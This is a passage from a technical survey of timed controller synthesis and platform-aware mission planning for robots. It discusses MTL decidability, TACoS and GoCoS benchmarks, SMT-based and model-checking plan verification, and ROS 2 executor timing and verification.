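The restriction to finite runs is awkward for robots meant to work indefinitely. Safety MTL avoids it by allowing "always" without a time limit but requiring one for "until" and "eventually". If a run breaks such a rule, it does so after a finite time. A patrol robot could be required to always have its arm calibrated during a pick, or to answer every request within ten seconds, but not to eventually return to its charger with no deadline. The positive result is for timed automata, and Hofmann suggests extending it to Golog programs that never end.

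The domain has to be finite because MTL formulas cannot quantify over objects. Even with a finite domain, the programs may only reset clocks and compare them with fixed numbers. Hofmann shows that if fluents could store times and a program could add to and subtract from them, a program with a few fluents could simulate a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine ever stops.

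### The worst case

Even when an algorithm exists, it can be extremely slow. Ouaknine and Worrell proved in 2005 that an algorithm can decide whether some finite timed word satisfies a given MTL formula, but that no primitive recursive function of the formula's length n bounds the running time of any such algorithm. This rules out bounds such as 2ⁿ, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, and even a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. Hofmann's method inherits this worst-case running time.

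The worst case comes from formulas that require the monitor to store huge numbers of events, so we can infer little from it about a typical camera rule. Hofmann points out that reachability for timed automata is also hard in the worst case, yet UPPAAL solves large instances. We can only find out whether controller synthesis is practical by measuring it.

### TACoS and the railroad crossings

Hofmann and Schupp (2021) present TACoS, which was, to their knowledge, the first tool to compute controllers for timed automata from MTL requirements. It labels nodes while still building the search tree, abandons parts that can no longer affect the result, and merges nodes it reaches more than once.

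The order of the search greatly affects how long it takes. On one problem, a breadth-first search took 54 seconds on average, a random order 13 seconds, and the best heuristic 4 seconds. This heuristic gives priority to nodes where more of the bad behavior has yet to happen, and to the environment's actions over the controller's.

In one benchmark, a robot transports goods and has to switch its camera on one second before it picks anything up or puts it down. The camera must not run for more than four seconds at a time. TACoS found a controller in 0.13 seconds, using 16 threads. However, the drive takes exactly three seconds, so this benchmark lacks the difficulty described in the previous section, which came from not knowing when the robot would arrive.

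In the hardest benchmark, a train passes one or more crossings, and the controller must close each gate before the train enters and open it after the train leaves. In the table, the distances are the time units before each crossing, and the times are averages over five runs with 16 threads.

| Distances | States of the input automaton | Nodes in the search | Time (s) | States of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
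| 2, 2 | 144 | 9,300 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 4, 4 | 144 | 32,400 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 8, 8 | 144 | 111,000 | 280 | 45 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 832 | 134,000 | 35 | 74 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 832 | 448,000 | 18,768 | 101 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 832 | 493,000 | 36,537 | 103 |

With three crossings, increasing a single distance from one to two raised the time from 35 seconds to more than five hours, although the input automaton stayed the same size and the search had only about three times as many nodes. The last problem took ten hours, or about 160 hours of processor time. The controllers stayed small enough for a robot to store and run easily, and almost all the computation goes into finding them.

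### Two-action programs that take 47 minutes

Hofmann's thesis extends TACoS to Golog programs in a tool called GoCoS. GoCoS cannot yet combine a program with a separate timed automaton, so the program has to include the platform's actions. Clocks can only measure how long an action has been running.

The camera experiments extend the drive-and-grasp example from the previous section. The robot must not grasp within k seconds of an entry with the camera off, where the earlier example used one second. In one version, the program still boots the camera and shuts it down once. In the other, it may do so any number of times until the robot holds the object. In the household experiment, a robot must take a cup from a table to the sink, and k is the time between aligning with the table and grasping. The table shows average processor times over five runs, and a dash means the thesis reports no measurement.

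| k | Camera, one boot (s) | Camera, any number of boots (s) | Household (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 42 | 47 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,849 | 243 |
| 4 | 19 | not finished | 334 |
| 5 | 25 | not finished | – |
| 10 | 100 | not finished | – |

("Not finished" means that the tool did not end within what Hofmann calls a reasonable time.)

A program with two task actions and a camera loop can take 47 minutes. Taptenc adapts a plan of 50 actions in under a minute, but only because it can set all the times itself. For the program with the loop, going from k = 2 to k = 3 roughly doubles the number of nodes but multiplies the time by almost 70. Hofmann suspects that the search reaches many nodes by many different paths, for instance by running the loop once or twice. The growth in the household experiment probably occurs because actions may take any amount of time, so the controller has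 to cover many possible endings.

The short time scales in these experiments also help. The drive with the camera takes one or two seconds, and k is at most 10. The drive in the fetch example takes up to 45 seconds. With K = 45, each clock has 92 regions instead of six, and measuring the camera's warm-up to the nearest half second raises this to 182. A designer can reduce the number of regions by rounding the time ranges, as long as they still include everything the hardware might do. But wider ranges give the environment more freedom, so a controller may no longer exist.

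Symbolic techniques like UPPAAL's, which handle many clock values as one group, could avoid some of this computation, but Hofmann notes that TACoS still lacks them. The later journal article *Controlling Timed Automata against MTL Specifications with TACoS* (Hofmann and Schupp, 2023) explains the approach again and presents two examples in more detail.

Another option is to restrict the logic, but this does not always make synthesis decidable. In the fragment *MTL₀,∞*, every interval starts at zero or has no upper end, so it can express "within four seconds" but not "between one and two seconds from now". *Practical Controller Synthesis for MTL0,∞* (2017) reports that controller synthesis is undecidable even for this fragment, although checking a finished system against such a formula is decidable. The paper therefore proposes an approximation that replaces the exact monitor with deterministic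 ones that are slightly too strict or too lenient. A controller that satisfies the stricter version is correct, but if none exists, there may still be one that satisfies the original requirement.

Some requirements don't need a temporal logic. For example, the rule that the camera must run throughout a pick forbids every state in which the robot is picking and the camera is not running. Tools such as UPPAAL-Tiga, which compute controllers that avoid or reach given states of a timed automaton, can handle such a rule directly.

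### Giving up clock times

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, by Hofmann and Claßen, drops clocks and allows a much richer description of the world. Its requirements are written in LTLf, a logic for finite runs, and concern only the order of events.

Without clocks, the domain no longer has to be finite. For example, when a robot pushes a trolley into another room, everything on the trolley moves too, and one rule can describe this without listing the objects or limiting their number. The initial state may also be only partly known. The method sorts the possible worlds into a finite number of types, where worlds of the same type behave identically with respect to the program and the requirement. Since there are also no clock values to track, the whole game is finite and needs no well-quasi-order.

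This works under three restrictions:

- Formulas about the world may use only two variables, though they may count objects.
- The rules for what an action affects must not depend on each other in a circle. For example, if the rule for an object's room refers to what is on the trolley, the rule for what is on the trolley must not refer back to rooms.
- Every action in the program must name its objects, so the program cannot pick an arbitrary object during execution.

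Dropping any one of these restrictions makes the problem undecidable. Under the third, the trolley may carry any number of objects, but the robot can individually handle only those that the program names.

As with the timed method, a robot with incomplete knowledge must still be able to observe the facts its choices depend on, because the strategy takes the actual world as one of its inputs.

The 2025 method requires strategies to keep reaching points where the program may stop and the robot chooses no further action. This rules out a controller that switches the robot's camera on and off forever, which the timed method accepts.

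How much a robot loses without clock times depends on its requirements. The repaired calibration rule concerns only order, so LTLf can express it. The program can handle a minimum delay by using a timer. For example, if the camera has to run for one second before a grasp, the program can start a timer when the boot ends, treat the timer's end as an environment action, and forbid grasping until then.

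The trick fails for deadlines. Suppose the camera may be on for at most the last four seconds of a drive, and a four-second timer starts when the camera begins to boot. In an untimed model, the environment can always end the timer before the robot arrives, even if the robot is only a second away. So no strategy can guarantee that the camera comes on during the drive and the robot still meets the deadline. A requirement like this needs a model that includes how long the drive can take.

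## How is a plan found that is safe whatever the hardware does?

A controller reacts to events during the run, but computing one can take hours even for a small problem. A fixed schedule is simpler to carry out, and it is also safe if its times leave enough room for everything the hardware might do. The schedules of Viehmann and colleagues are not guaranteed to leave that much room. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* criticizes their method for checking only whether *some* run of the platform fits the plan, when the plan should work in *every* run.

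To see the difference in the camera example, suppose the drive takes exactly 30 seconds and the pick starts on arrival. As before, the camera must stay off until the last four seconds of the drive, and it takes more than two but less than four seconds to warm up.

| Boot | Warm-up of 2.5 seconds | Warm-up of 3.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| second 27.5 | ready at 30, just in time | ready at 31.4, after the pick has started |
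| second 26 | ready at 28.5 | ready at 29.9 |

Both boot times pass the check of Viehmann and colleagues because the plan works for at least one warm-up time in each case. But only booting at second 26 works for every warm-up time the model allows. Booting earlier breaks the four-second rule, and if the boot is later, a camera that warms up slowly is not ready on arrival.

The two checks ask different questions:

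```
some run:   Are there action times and a platform run that together meet the requirements?
every run:  Are there action times with which all platform runs meet the requirements?
```

In logical notation, the first question has the form ∃∃ ("there is ... and there is ...") and the second ∃∀ ("there is ... such that for all ..."). If the robot controlled every step of its hardware, including when the camera becomes ready, each schedule would allow only one run, and both questions would have the same answer.

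### Valid, executable and safe

Platform-Aware Mission Planning, or PAMP, is the name of the problem that the paper defines. A PAMP problem has three parts:

- A planning problem with a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a range of possible durations, conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout, and effects at its start and end.
- A timed automaton for the platform. The start and the end of every planning action are commands, which appear as labels on the automaton's transitions. The other transitions are internal, and the platform may take them whenever their guards allow.
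- A set of bad states of the platform.

A plan lists actions with their start times and durations. It solves the problem if it is *valid*, *executable* and *safe*. A plan is valid if it reaches the goal according to the planning problem. It is executable if the platform can accept each command at the planned time, whatever internal steps the platform has taken so far. It is safe if no platform run that follows the plan enters a bad state by the time of the last command.

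Safety alone is not enough, because its definition covers only runs that carry out all the commands. If the platform cannot accept a plan's second command, there are no such runs, so the plan counts as safe even though it cannot be completed.

The definition of executability has a similar gap. In a timed automaton, a state's invariant can expire when no transition out of the state is available, and then time cannot advance. If this happens before the next command is due, the run never reaches the point where the command would fail, so the definition ignores this case. A designer should therefore check separately that the platform model never blocks time.

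PAMP has no temporal logic, so the designer has to build the requirements into the automaton. For the four-second rule, the designer would add a clock that starts when the camera boots, and a bad state that the platform can enter if the robot is still driving more than four seconds later. This is more work than writing one until-chain, but it avoids the pitfalls of the pointwise semantics.

The plan also sets when each of its actions ends, as in the method of Viehmann and colleagues. Only the internal steps are outside its control. To represent a drive of uncertain length, a designer can make the arrival an internal step and let the platform accept the command "end of drive" only afterward. For the earlier drive of 30 to just under 45 seconds, a fixed plan has to boot the camera at second 41, end the drive at second 45 and start the pick immediately afterward. This is safe, but a robot that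 arrives at second 30 stands still for 15 seconds. With the controller from the earlier example, the robot always waits less than four seconds.

### Three plans for a factory

The paper's example is an industrial process in which a machine has to complete two Work steps. In the planning problem, Work can happen only while the Process action is running, and a third action, Cooldown, has no effect.

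The platform model adds a cooling requirement and a deadline. Each Work step heats a component, which has to cool before the next step, either during a wait of at least 10 time units or through a Cooldown of 2 units. Once more than 50 units have passed since the process began, the platform can enter a state called BAD after a Work step ends.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0 to 55 | 0 to 45 | 0 to 46 |
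| First Work step | 1 to 21 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 21 |
| Cooldown | none | none | 22 to 24 |
| Second Work step | 32 to 52 | 22 to 42 | 25 to 45 |
| Result | unsafe | not executable | solution |

(The times for plan 3 are one possible choice.)

All three plans are valid in the planning problem. Plan 2 fails on the platform because the component has cooled for only one unit when the second Work step is due to start, so the platform cannot accept the command.

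Plan 1 waits long enough, but its second Work step ends at 52, after the deadline. The platform can then enter BAD, for example at 53, but it may also stay where it is until the process ends at 55. A method that looks for one good run would therefore accept this plan.

If every Work step takes 20 units, as in the table, plan 1 misses the deadline whatever start times are chosen. Two steps and the 10-unit wait between them take exactly 50 units. PAMP does not allow two commands at the same moment, so the first step has to start slightly after the process does, and the second step then ends after the deadline. Using Cooldown instead of waiting takes only 2 units, which leaves enough time.

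Viehmann and colleagues would treat Cooldown as a platform action and add it to the finished plan. In PAMP, the planner has to choose Cooldown itself, although nothing in the planning problem favors that choice.

### One formula for the plan and the platform

The paper presents two algorithms. The first writes the whole problem as a single formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula about numbers and true-or-false statements true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) In words, the formula is:

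```
There are actions, start times and durations such that
    they form a valid plan, and
    for all platform runs:
        if the run has followed the first i commands,
            it can accept command i + 1 when it is due      (for every i)
        if the run has followed all the commands,
            it contains no bad state
```

The formula has to be finite, so it covers only plans with at most h commands and platform runs with at most κ × h steps. The designer supplies the constant κ, which is the largest possible ratio of steps in a platform run to commands in the plan. With h = 6 and κ = 2, for instance, the formula covers runs of up to 12 steps.

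The algorithm starts with a small h and increases it until the solver finds a solution. The paper proves that any plan it returns solves the problem, and that it eventually returns one if a solution exists. Both proofs assume that κ is correct. If no solution exists, the algorithm can keep increasing h forever, so a user who has waited a long time can't tell whether the problem is hard or impossible. For a fixed plan, by contrast, the reachability search of Viehmann and colleagues always ends with a yes or a no.

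This algorithm is slow because the solver has to find a plan and prove it safe at the same time.

### Proposing plans and refuting them

The second algorithm separates the two tasks. A planner called TAMER proposes plans without considering the platform, and a checker tests them against it.

TAMER searches through sequences of commands. For each sequence, it keeps a simple temporal network, which is a list of limits on the time between pairs of events, such as "Work ends 20 units after it starts". It discards a sequence if these limits contradict each other. A proposal is therefore a fixed order of commands with all the timings the planning problem allows for it.

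The checker considers the first command of the proposal, then the first two, and so on. Each time, it asks the SMT solver whether some timing of these commands is executable and safe in all platform runs. The formula is like the one above, but much simpler because the actions are known. If such a timing exists for the complete sequence, the solver's values give the plan's times. If the solver finds that no such timing exists at some step, the commands checked in that step are a bad prefix, and the planner discards every sequence that begins with it.

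For the factory, the process could go like this:

1. The planner proposes Process with two Work steps and no Cooldown, which is the shortest plan in its model.
2. The checker accepts the first four commands, up to the start of the second Work step, provided that this step starts at least 10 units after the first one ends.
3. The fifth command, which ends the second Work step, comes after the deadline in every timing. The checker rejects the first five commands.
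4. The planner has to find a sequence that begins differently, and eventually inserts Cooldown between the two Work steps.

The ban has to cover every timing, because otherwise the planner could respond to failures forever by moving one action by a tenth of a unit. The ban can also cover every continuation, because no later command can undo what the platform may already have done.

However, a ban contains no information about why the prefix failed, so the planner may next try Cooldown where it is useless, such as before the first Work step. A ban also applies to only one exact order of commands, so if the robot does something unrelated in the meantime, the same conflict can recur and need another ban.

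The paper proves the same guarantees for this loop as for the single formula. The loop may also run forever if the problem has no solution.

### The price of checking longer runs

The experiments use the factory problem and a rover problem. The rover has to send messages from certain places in a row and finish at the last one. Moving to the next place takes 1 time unit, while jumping to a more distant place takes 100. A jump can replace several moves, so a planner may prefer it. But the rover's communication unit goes into standby after 30 time units without a message, and waking it uses so much energy that the designer classifies this as a bad state. The rover must therefore move one place at a time once it has sent its first message.

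The factory problem comes in two versions, with the deadline either in the planning problem or in the platform model. The rover instances vary in the number of places and messages, the factory instances vary in the number of Work steps and the deadline, and both vary in κ. Each attempt had a limit of four hours and 20 GB of memory. The table shows how many instances each algorithm solved.

| κ | Single formula | Loop |
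|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 130 |

The loop solved more instances and was generally faster. It needed between one and eight rounds, so a few bans were enough in these problems. A platform with many unrelated actions could need far more.

Increasing κ from 2 to 5 reduced the number of instances the loop solved by almost four fifths. For the factory problem with the deadline in the planning part, neither algorithm solved any instances once κ reached 4. However, if κ is too low, the algorithms can return unsafe plans.

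Suppose a gripper's driver retries a failed grasp, and every attempt is an internal step. After the twentieth failure, the gripper jams, which is a bad state. For a plan with six commands and κ = 2, the algorithm checks only runs with at most 12 steps. The gripper cannot jam within 12 steps, so the algorithm finds no problem and returns the plan as safe. The platform model allows the run with 20 failures, but the formula does not include it.

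To choose κ correctly, a designer must know how many internal steps the platform can take between two commands. That number may be large if the steps are short, and a model may place no limit on it.

### A truck that slows down with its load

Later that year, the same four researchers removed the bound in *Generalizing Platform-Aware Mission Planning for Infinite-State Timed Transition Systems* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025), so that they could check platform runs of any length. They also replaced the timed automaton with a more general model, whose variables can be real numbers and whose transitions can calculate with them. A single safety requirement can now refer to both the planner's fluents and the platform's variables.

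Their example is a truck that has to take two packages from L1 to L3. In the planning problem, a drive takes between 100 and 500 time units and always ends at the chosen place. In the platform model, L1, L2 and L3 are at positions 0, 100 and 200 on a line, and the distance the truck covers depends on its load:

distance = duration of the drive / weight

The empty truck has a weight of 1, and each package adds 1. A timed automaton cannot represent this rule, because it can only compare clocks with fixed numbers.

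Two safety requirements apply whenever the truck unloads. It must be within 10 units of one of the three places, and its position in the platform model must match its place in the planning problem.

- **Both packages in one drive of 200 units.** The weight is 3, so the truck stops at position 66.7. This is more than 10 units from any of the places, so unloading there violates the first requirement.
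- **One package in a drive of 200 units.** The weight is 2, so the truck stops at position 100. It is exactly at L2, and the first requirement holds. But according to the planning problem it is at L3, so the plan would count a package as delivered that is only halfway there. Only the second requirement rules this out.
- **One package at a time, with 400 units for each loaded drive.** The truck covers 400 / 2 = 200 units of distance and reaches L3. It drives back empty in 200 units and fetches the other package in the same way. This plan is a solution and ends at time 1,010.

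Panjkovic and colleagues explain that the last plan is safe because the truck carries only one package at a time. Carrying one package at a time is sufficient for safety but not necessary. With both packages, a direct drive to L3 would take 600 units, over the limit of 500. But the truck can drive to L2 in 300 units and then to L3 in another 300, and its position is correct after each drive. Including loading and unloading, this plan ends at about 610. It is not in the paper but meets all of the paper's conditions. The method searches for a safe plan and doesn't try to find the fastest one, so a user who cares about speed may have to keep looking after the first answer.

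The first paper requires a plan to be safe only until its last command. The new version also covers everything the platform can do after the plan ends. Suppose a plan ends by lifting an object so heavy that the arm overheats two minutes later. The first definition accepts this plan, but the new one rejects it. The tool supports both definitions.

### Removing the timings that fail

The new algorithm keeps the loop of proposals and bans but changes the check. It turns the proposed sequence into a transition system with one state for each command. The command times t₁, t₂, ... are unknown constants in this system, and a formula ψ describes which values they can still have. If a command is due and the platform cannot accept it, the system enters a failure state.

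The algorithm combines this system with the platform model and passes the result to nuXmv, a model checker that can handle infinitely many states. It searches for a run that reaches either a bad state or the failure state. If it finds one, the algorithm keeps the order of the steps in that run and works out all the command times for which the same steps could happen. It then removes these times from ψ:

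new ψ(t) = ψ(t) and not (there are clock values c with which the failing steps are possible at times t)

The search then starts again with the remaining timings. If nuXmv proves that none of them can fail, the algorithm moves on to the next command. If no timings remain, it bans the prefix.

In the camera example, the drive again takes exactly 30 seconds, and we treat the arrival and the start of the pick as one event. At first, the boot can happen at any time b during the drive.

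1. Suppose the model checker finds a run with b = 29 in which the camera is still warming up when the pick is due. The same steps are possible whenever the warm-up can last longer than 30 − b seconds. Since a warm-up can take anything up to four seconds, this is the case for every b after 26, and the algorithm removes all of these times.
2. It then finds a run with b = 10, in which the robot is still driving more than four seconds after the boot. The same can happen for every b before 26, so the algorithm removes these times too.
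3. Only b = 26 remains. The model checker proves that no run can fail, so the algorithm accepts this time.

Two failures were enough to rule out infinitely many boot times, and the result is the only one that works for every warm-up.

Panjkovic and colleagues also explain how to allow several commands at the same moment. The platform could process the commands in any order, so the model checker has to cover every order, and the plan is acceptable only if each one is safe.

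They prove that every plan the algorithm returns is a solution. Unlike the first paper, they do not prove that the algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists. When runs can be any length, infinitely many orders of steps can fail, and the algorithm may remove them one by one without ever finishing. The model checker may also fail to answer, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that calculates with unbounded numbers can reach a bad state.

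### What the correct bound does to the first method

The experiments reuse the factory and rover problems and add three new ones. The first is similar to the truck example. In the second, called Fix, a robot has to repair objects, and each object may need more than one attempt. The platform model limits the number of attempts an object can need, but the planning problem does not contain this limit. In the third, called Battery, every recharge adds an uncertain amount, and the charge in the planning problem must stay close to the charge in the platform model.

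To compare the new algorithm with the old ones, Panjkovic and colleagues worked out the correct κ for each problem by hand. They also ran the old algorithms with κ = 2, which is too low for many of the instances. The time and memory limits were the same as in the first paper. The table shows the number of instances solved under the first paper's definition of safety. The factory, Fix and truck rows each combine two versions of the problem.

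| Problem | Old loop, κ = 2 | Old loop, correct κ | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 19 | 0 | 11 |
| Rover | 44 | 1 | 40 |
| Fix | 16 | 2 | 27 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 79 | 3 | 94 |

The single formula solved 59 instances with κ = 2 and one with the correct κ.

The old loop with κ = 2 solved more factory and rover instances than the new algorithm. However, the plan is wrong for some of the 79 instances. Panjkovic and colleagues report that this happened in many cases but do not give a number. The fair comparison is 3 against 94, because only these two columns contain plans that are safe in every run.

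The middle column also casts doubt on the first paper's results. In that paper, the loop still solved 13 rover instances with κ = 5, but with the correct value it solves only one, which suggests that the correct value is higher than 5. The factory results are similar, so the first paper's successes all used values of κ that were probably too low. This means that few, if any, of its 130 solutions came from a check of every possible platform run. The plans may still be safe, but the paper's computations don't prove that they are.

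The new algorithm performed about equally well under both definitions of safety. It solved 119 instances when safety was required only until the plan ended and 122 when it was also required afterward. These totals include 25 instances of the battery and truck problems with requirements that link the planner's fluents to the platform's variables. Users can therefore ask for the stronger guarantee with little loss in performance, at least in problems like these.

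The Fix problem shows that a fixed plan can include unnecessary actions even when the computation succeeds. If an object can need up to five repair attempts, the plan has to contain five for every object, even if the first one works. A robot that could inspect the object would stop as soon as it was repaired. Panjkovic and colleagues note the connection to conformant planning, which looks for plans that work without observations during the run. Their method is therefore most useful where observation is impossible or where the worst case is not much worse than the usual one.

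All of these experiments measure computation on invented problems. Neither paper tests a plan on a physical robot.

Direct successors are hard to find so far. ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, lists no titles for 2026 that mention platform-aware planning. *Two papers accepted at ICAPS 2026* (La Farciola, 2026) summarizes the most similar method, by Tosello, Micheli and others, for places such as automated warehouses. A scheduler proposes when each robot should carry out its tasks, and a motion planner checks whether the robots can move that way without colliding. If they can't, the motion planner reports where the conflict is and how the timing would have to change, which is more helpful than a banned prefix. But the motion planner checks whether suitable movements exist, so it again tests whether some run works rather than whether every run does.

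## Do the modelled timings hold on a running robot?

All the methods so far take the numbers in the platform model as given. If the model sets the camera's maximum warm-up time at four seconds but the real camera sometimes takes five, a plan that is safe in every run of the model can still make the robot reach for an object it cannot see.

### Where the seconds come from

A data sheet may list a camera's start-up time, but the figure usually covers only the device, measured under the manufacturer's test conditions. The plan needs the time from the boot command to the first image that the object detector can use, which also includes delays from the driver, the operating system and message delivery.

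Worst-case execution-time analysis can compute an upper limit on how long software will take without running it. It considers every path through the code, with a maximum number of repetitions for each loop, and adds up the longest time the processor could need for each step. If the description of the processor is right, the program will never exceed this limit, though the limit may be far above any time that occurs in practice. The analysis does not work for motors, or for drivers whose code only the manufacturer can see.

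Engineers can also use a program to learn a timed automaton from logs. The program treats moments in the logs as the same state if the component behaved alike after them, and it sets the guards and invariants from the shortest and longest times it finds. The learned automaton can reveal transitions that a human modeler forgot, but its time limits are still only the observed extremes.

A running robot can exceed the longest time measured in testing. Suppose an engineer boots a camera 100 times and the slowest boot takes 3.8 seconds. The robot then boots it another 100 times under the same conditions. The slowest of all 200 boots is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is a 50 percent chance that at least one of the robot's boots will take longer than 3.8 seconds. If the engineer had tested 1,000 boots, the chance of exceeding the slowest one would still be 9 percent (100 out of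 1,100).

It is better to choose the limit before testing it. If 300 boots all take less than four seconds, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one boot in a hundred takes longer. But this only applies to conditions like those of the test, and a cold room or a busy processor can slow every boot. A generous safety margin helps, although too wide a range may leave no plan or controller that works.

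### Delays in the robot's own software

Some delays come from the software that runs the plan. Many robots use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. A ROS 2 program consists of nodes that exchange messages. Nodes do their work in callbacks, which are functions triggered by events such as a message arriving or a timer expiring.

In ROS 2, a component called the executor decides which callback runs next. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the executor's rules match no scheduling method that researchers had previously studied. The default executor collects the callbacks that are ready, runs them one after another with timers first, and looks for new ones only when the whole batch is done. A callback that becomes ready after the executor has looked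 must wait for the batch to finish, whatever its priority. Each batch contains a callback at most once, so if a timer expires several times during a batch, some of its runs are lost.

For example, suppose a timer checks every 0.1 seconds whether a platform action is due. The executor has just started a batch with an image callback that takes 0.25 seconds and a map callback that takes 0.3 seconds. If the timer expires right after that, its check runs about 0.55 seconds late. In the earlier example with a drive of exactly 30 seconds, booting the camera at second 26 was the only choice that worked for every warm-up time. If the boot command goes out half a second late, at second 26.5, a camera that needs 3.9 seconds is not ready until second 30.4, after the pick has started.

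Backeman and Seceleanu point out in *Verifying ROS-based Applications Using Timed and Stochastic Timed Automata* that a task that finishes early can make the robot react later. A simple example follows from the executor's rules. Task A starts at millisecond 0 and takes at most 10 milliseconds. A message for a map task, which takes 50 milliseconds, arrives at millisecond 5. A message for a stop task, which takes 2 milliseconds and has priority over the map task, arrives at millisecond 9.

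| | A takes 10 ms | A takes 8 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Next batch | map and stop | map only |
| Stop task runs | from 10 to 12 | from 58 to 60 |
| Reaction time | 3 ms | 51 ms |

If every task in the model took its longest time, the slow reaction would not appear. Backeman and Seceleanu therefore give each task a range of execution times and use UPPAAL to search all combinations. For larger systems they use statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs to estimate how likely a property is to hold but cannot fully guarantee it.

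The executor's rules also change between releases. Up to the Dashing release, timers did not have to wait for the end of a batch. Casini and colleagues describe experiments in which timers ran much later in newer releases, and they report that the Jazzy release moved toward running callbacks in order of arrival. A model that fits a robot today may therefore no longer fit after a software update.

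### Models and recorded runs

*A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (Dust, Gu and colleagues, 2025) fills in UPPAAL models from recordings of a running system. A tracing tool logs when each callback runs, and a series of conversions turns the log into parameters such as execution times and timer periods. One model checks single callbacks for delays and overflowing message buffers, and the other computes how long a chain of callbacks can take from sensor to actuator.

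To validate the chain model, Dust and colleagues applied it to a published design for which another group had already calculated the limits. In one version, a sensor callback runs every 360 milliseconds and takes 10. Its data then pass through four more callbacks, the last of which drives the actuator. All the callbacks in the system together take 180 milliseconds. The numbers combine like this:

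```
sensor callback:        360 − 10 + 2 × 180  =    710 ms
four later callbacks:   4 × 180             =    720 ms
longest total delay:                           1,430 ms
```

This result and the seven others match the earlier calculations. (The paper's text gives twice the sum, or 360 milliseconds, for some of the later callbacks, but the published totals can be reproduced only with 180.) The callbacks in this chain need just 110 milliseconds of computing, so most of the delay is waiting. Adding up the execution times would underestimate the delay by a factor of 13.

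Dust and colleagues then recorded a benchmark that imitates the laser-scanner processing in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. They computed limits between 134 and 399 milliseconds for four chains. They did not compare these limits with measured delays for the same chains, so the experiment shows that one can apply the method to real software but doesn't show how accurate it is.

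The limits also depend on the longest execution time in the recording, which Dust and colleagues use as the worst case. The chain formula multiplies any error in that time. If one of the later callbacks in the example could take 40 milliseconds longer than its recorded maximum, the sum would rise to 220 milliseconds and the longest delay would rise by 240, to 1,670. Dust and colleagues add that their tracing tool misses some events, such as requests from one node to another, and that the analysis assumes a single executor runs all callbacks.

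*Modeling and Verification of ROS 2 Callback Concurrency Using UPPAAL Model Checker* (Shin, 2026) compares a model directly with execution logs and finds an error in both. The test node receives one kind of message every second and takes about one second to process it. Another kind arrives every two seconds and takes about two seconds to process. The executor's four threads could run four callbacks at once, but the callbacks belong to a group that allows only one at a time.

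In the log, the callback for the second kind of message never runs, because whenever it is ready, the callback for the first kind is also ready and runs first. The model checker finds the same behavior, and shows that it cannot occur in the same node if the callbacks are allowed to overlap. If the callback that never runs were the one that reports that the camera is running, the robot would wait forever, even if the camera automaton had no errors.

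Shin's model matches the logs on which callbacks run and in what order. It gives little information about how long they take in real time, because it doesn't specify when callbacks become ready and assumes the executor adds no delay. It is also slow to check. With five overlapping callbacks and four threads, UPPAAL needed about 25 minutes, and with five threads it did not finish within a few hours. Shin, like Dust and colleagues, tested software without a physical robot, so neither study covers the motors and sensors that most platform constraints are about.

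Another approach is to generate the model and the program from the same description. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes this for GenoM3, a language for specifying robot components. Its templates produce both the component's code and formal models in two languages, Fiacre and RT-BIP. An engine can run the RT-BIP model in place of the ordinary component and enforce the timing requirements as it runs. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a similar engine for Fiacre, called Hippo, which executes models linked to ordinary C or C++ functions. This keeps the states and transitions of the model and the program consistent, but someone still has to determine how long the functions take.

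### golog++: from the program to the robot

A running robot needs a system that sends each command at the right time and responds when the robot deviates from the schedule. *Portable High-level Agent Programming with golog++* (Mataré, Viehmann and colleagues) describes one for Golog programs. The example is a robot that stacks blocks. Its camera takes two to four seconds to boot, must be on while the robot moves a block, and must be off while the robot drives.

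golog++ first runs the program's planning step, which produces an abstract plan. It then adds platform actions and gives each action a time window, for which Mataré and colleagues suggest the method from Viehmann's thesis. Part of their example schedule looks like this:

| Window (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 to 21 | camera starts to boot |
| 1 to 5 | robot starts to align with the table |
| 3 to 5 | camera is ready |
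| 3 to 13 | robot is aligned |
| 13 to 15 | robot starts to move block B |
| 15 to 19 | block B is in place |

The controller works through this list in order. If the window for the next action has not opened yet, it sets a timer and waits. For events outside its control, such as the camera becoming ready, it waits for a report from the robot. If the camera takes five seconds to boot, the robot is therefore delayed until the camera is ready, rather than working without it.

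In *Integrating golog++ and ROS for Practical and Portable High-level Control*, Kirsch, Mataré and colleagues explain how golog++ connects to the robot. When the program starts an action, golog++ sends a goal to a ROS component, which carries it out and reports whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped early on request. The team demonstrated this on Pepper, a humanoid service robot, which pointed out objects on a table when spectators asked for them. The demonstration did not involve planning.

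If a component changes its state unexpectedly, golog++ computes a new schedule before it starts the next action. For example, if the camera reports an error while the robot is aligning itself, the new schedule can reset the camera and boot it again before the robot moves the block. If the error occurs while the robot is moving the block, a new schedule can't help, because the robot has already broken the rule that the camera must be on.

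Mataré and colleagues explain how the controller handles an action that is too early, but not one that is too late. In their evaluation, students in a lab course used golog++ to program three simulated robots for the RoboCup Logistics League. This showed that beginners can learn the language, but it did not test the timing.

### Choosing times as the run unfolds

The windows in the table depend on each other. The first one would allow the camera to boot at second 21, but the camera has to be ready by second 5. A program that dispatches actions therefore also needs the limits on the time between events, in the form of a simple temporal network. Suppose the camera may boot between seconds 20 and 26, the pick may start between seconds 26 and 30, and the pick must start at least four seconds after the camera boots. If the robot boots the camera at second 25, the dispatcher narrows the window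 for the pick to seconds 29 to 30.

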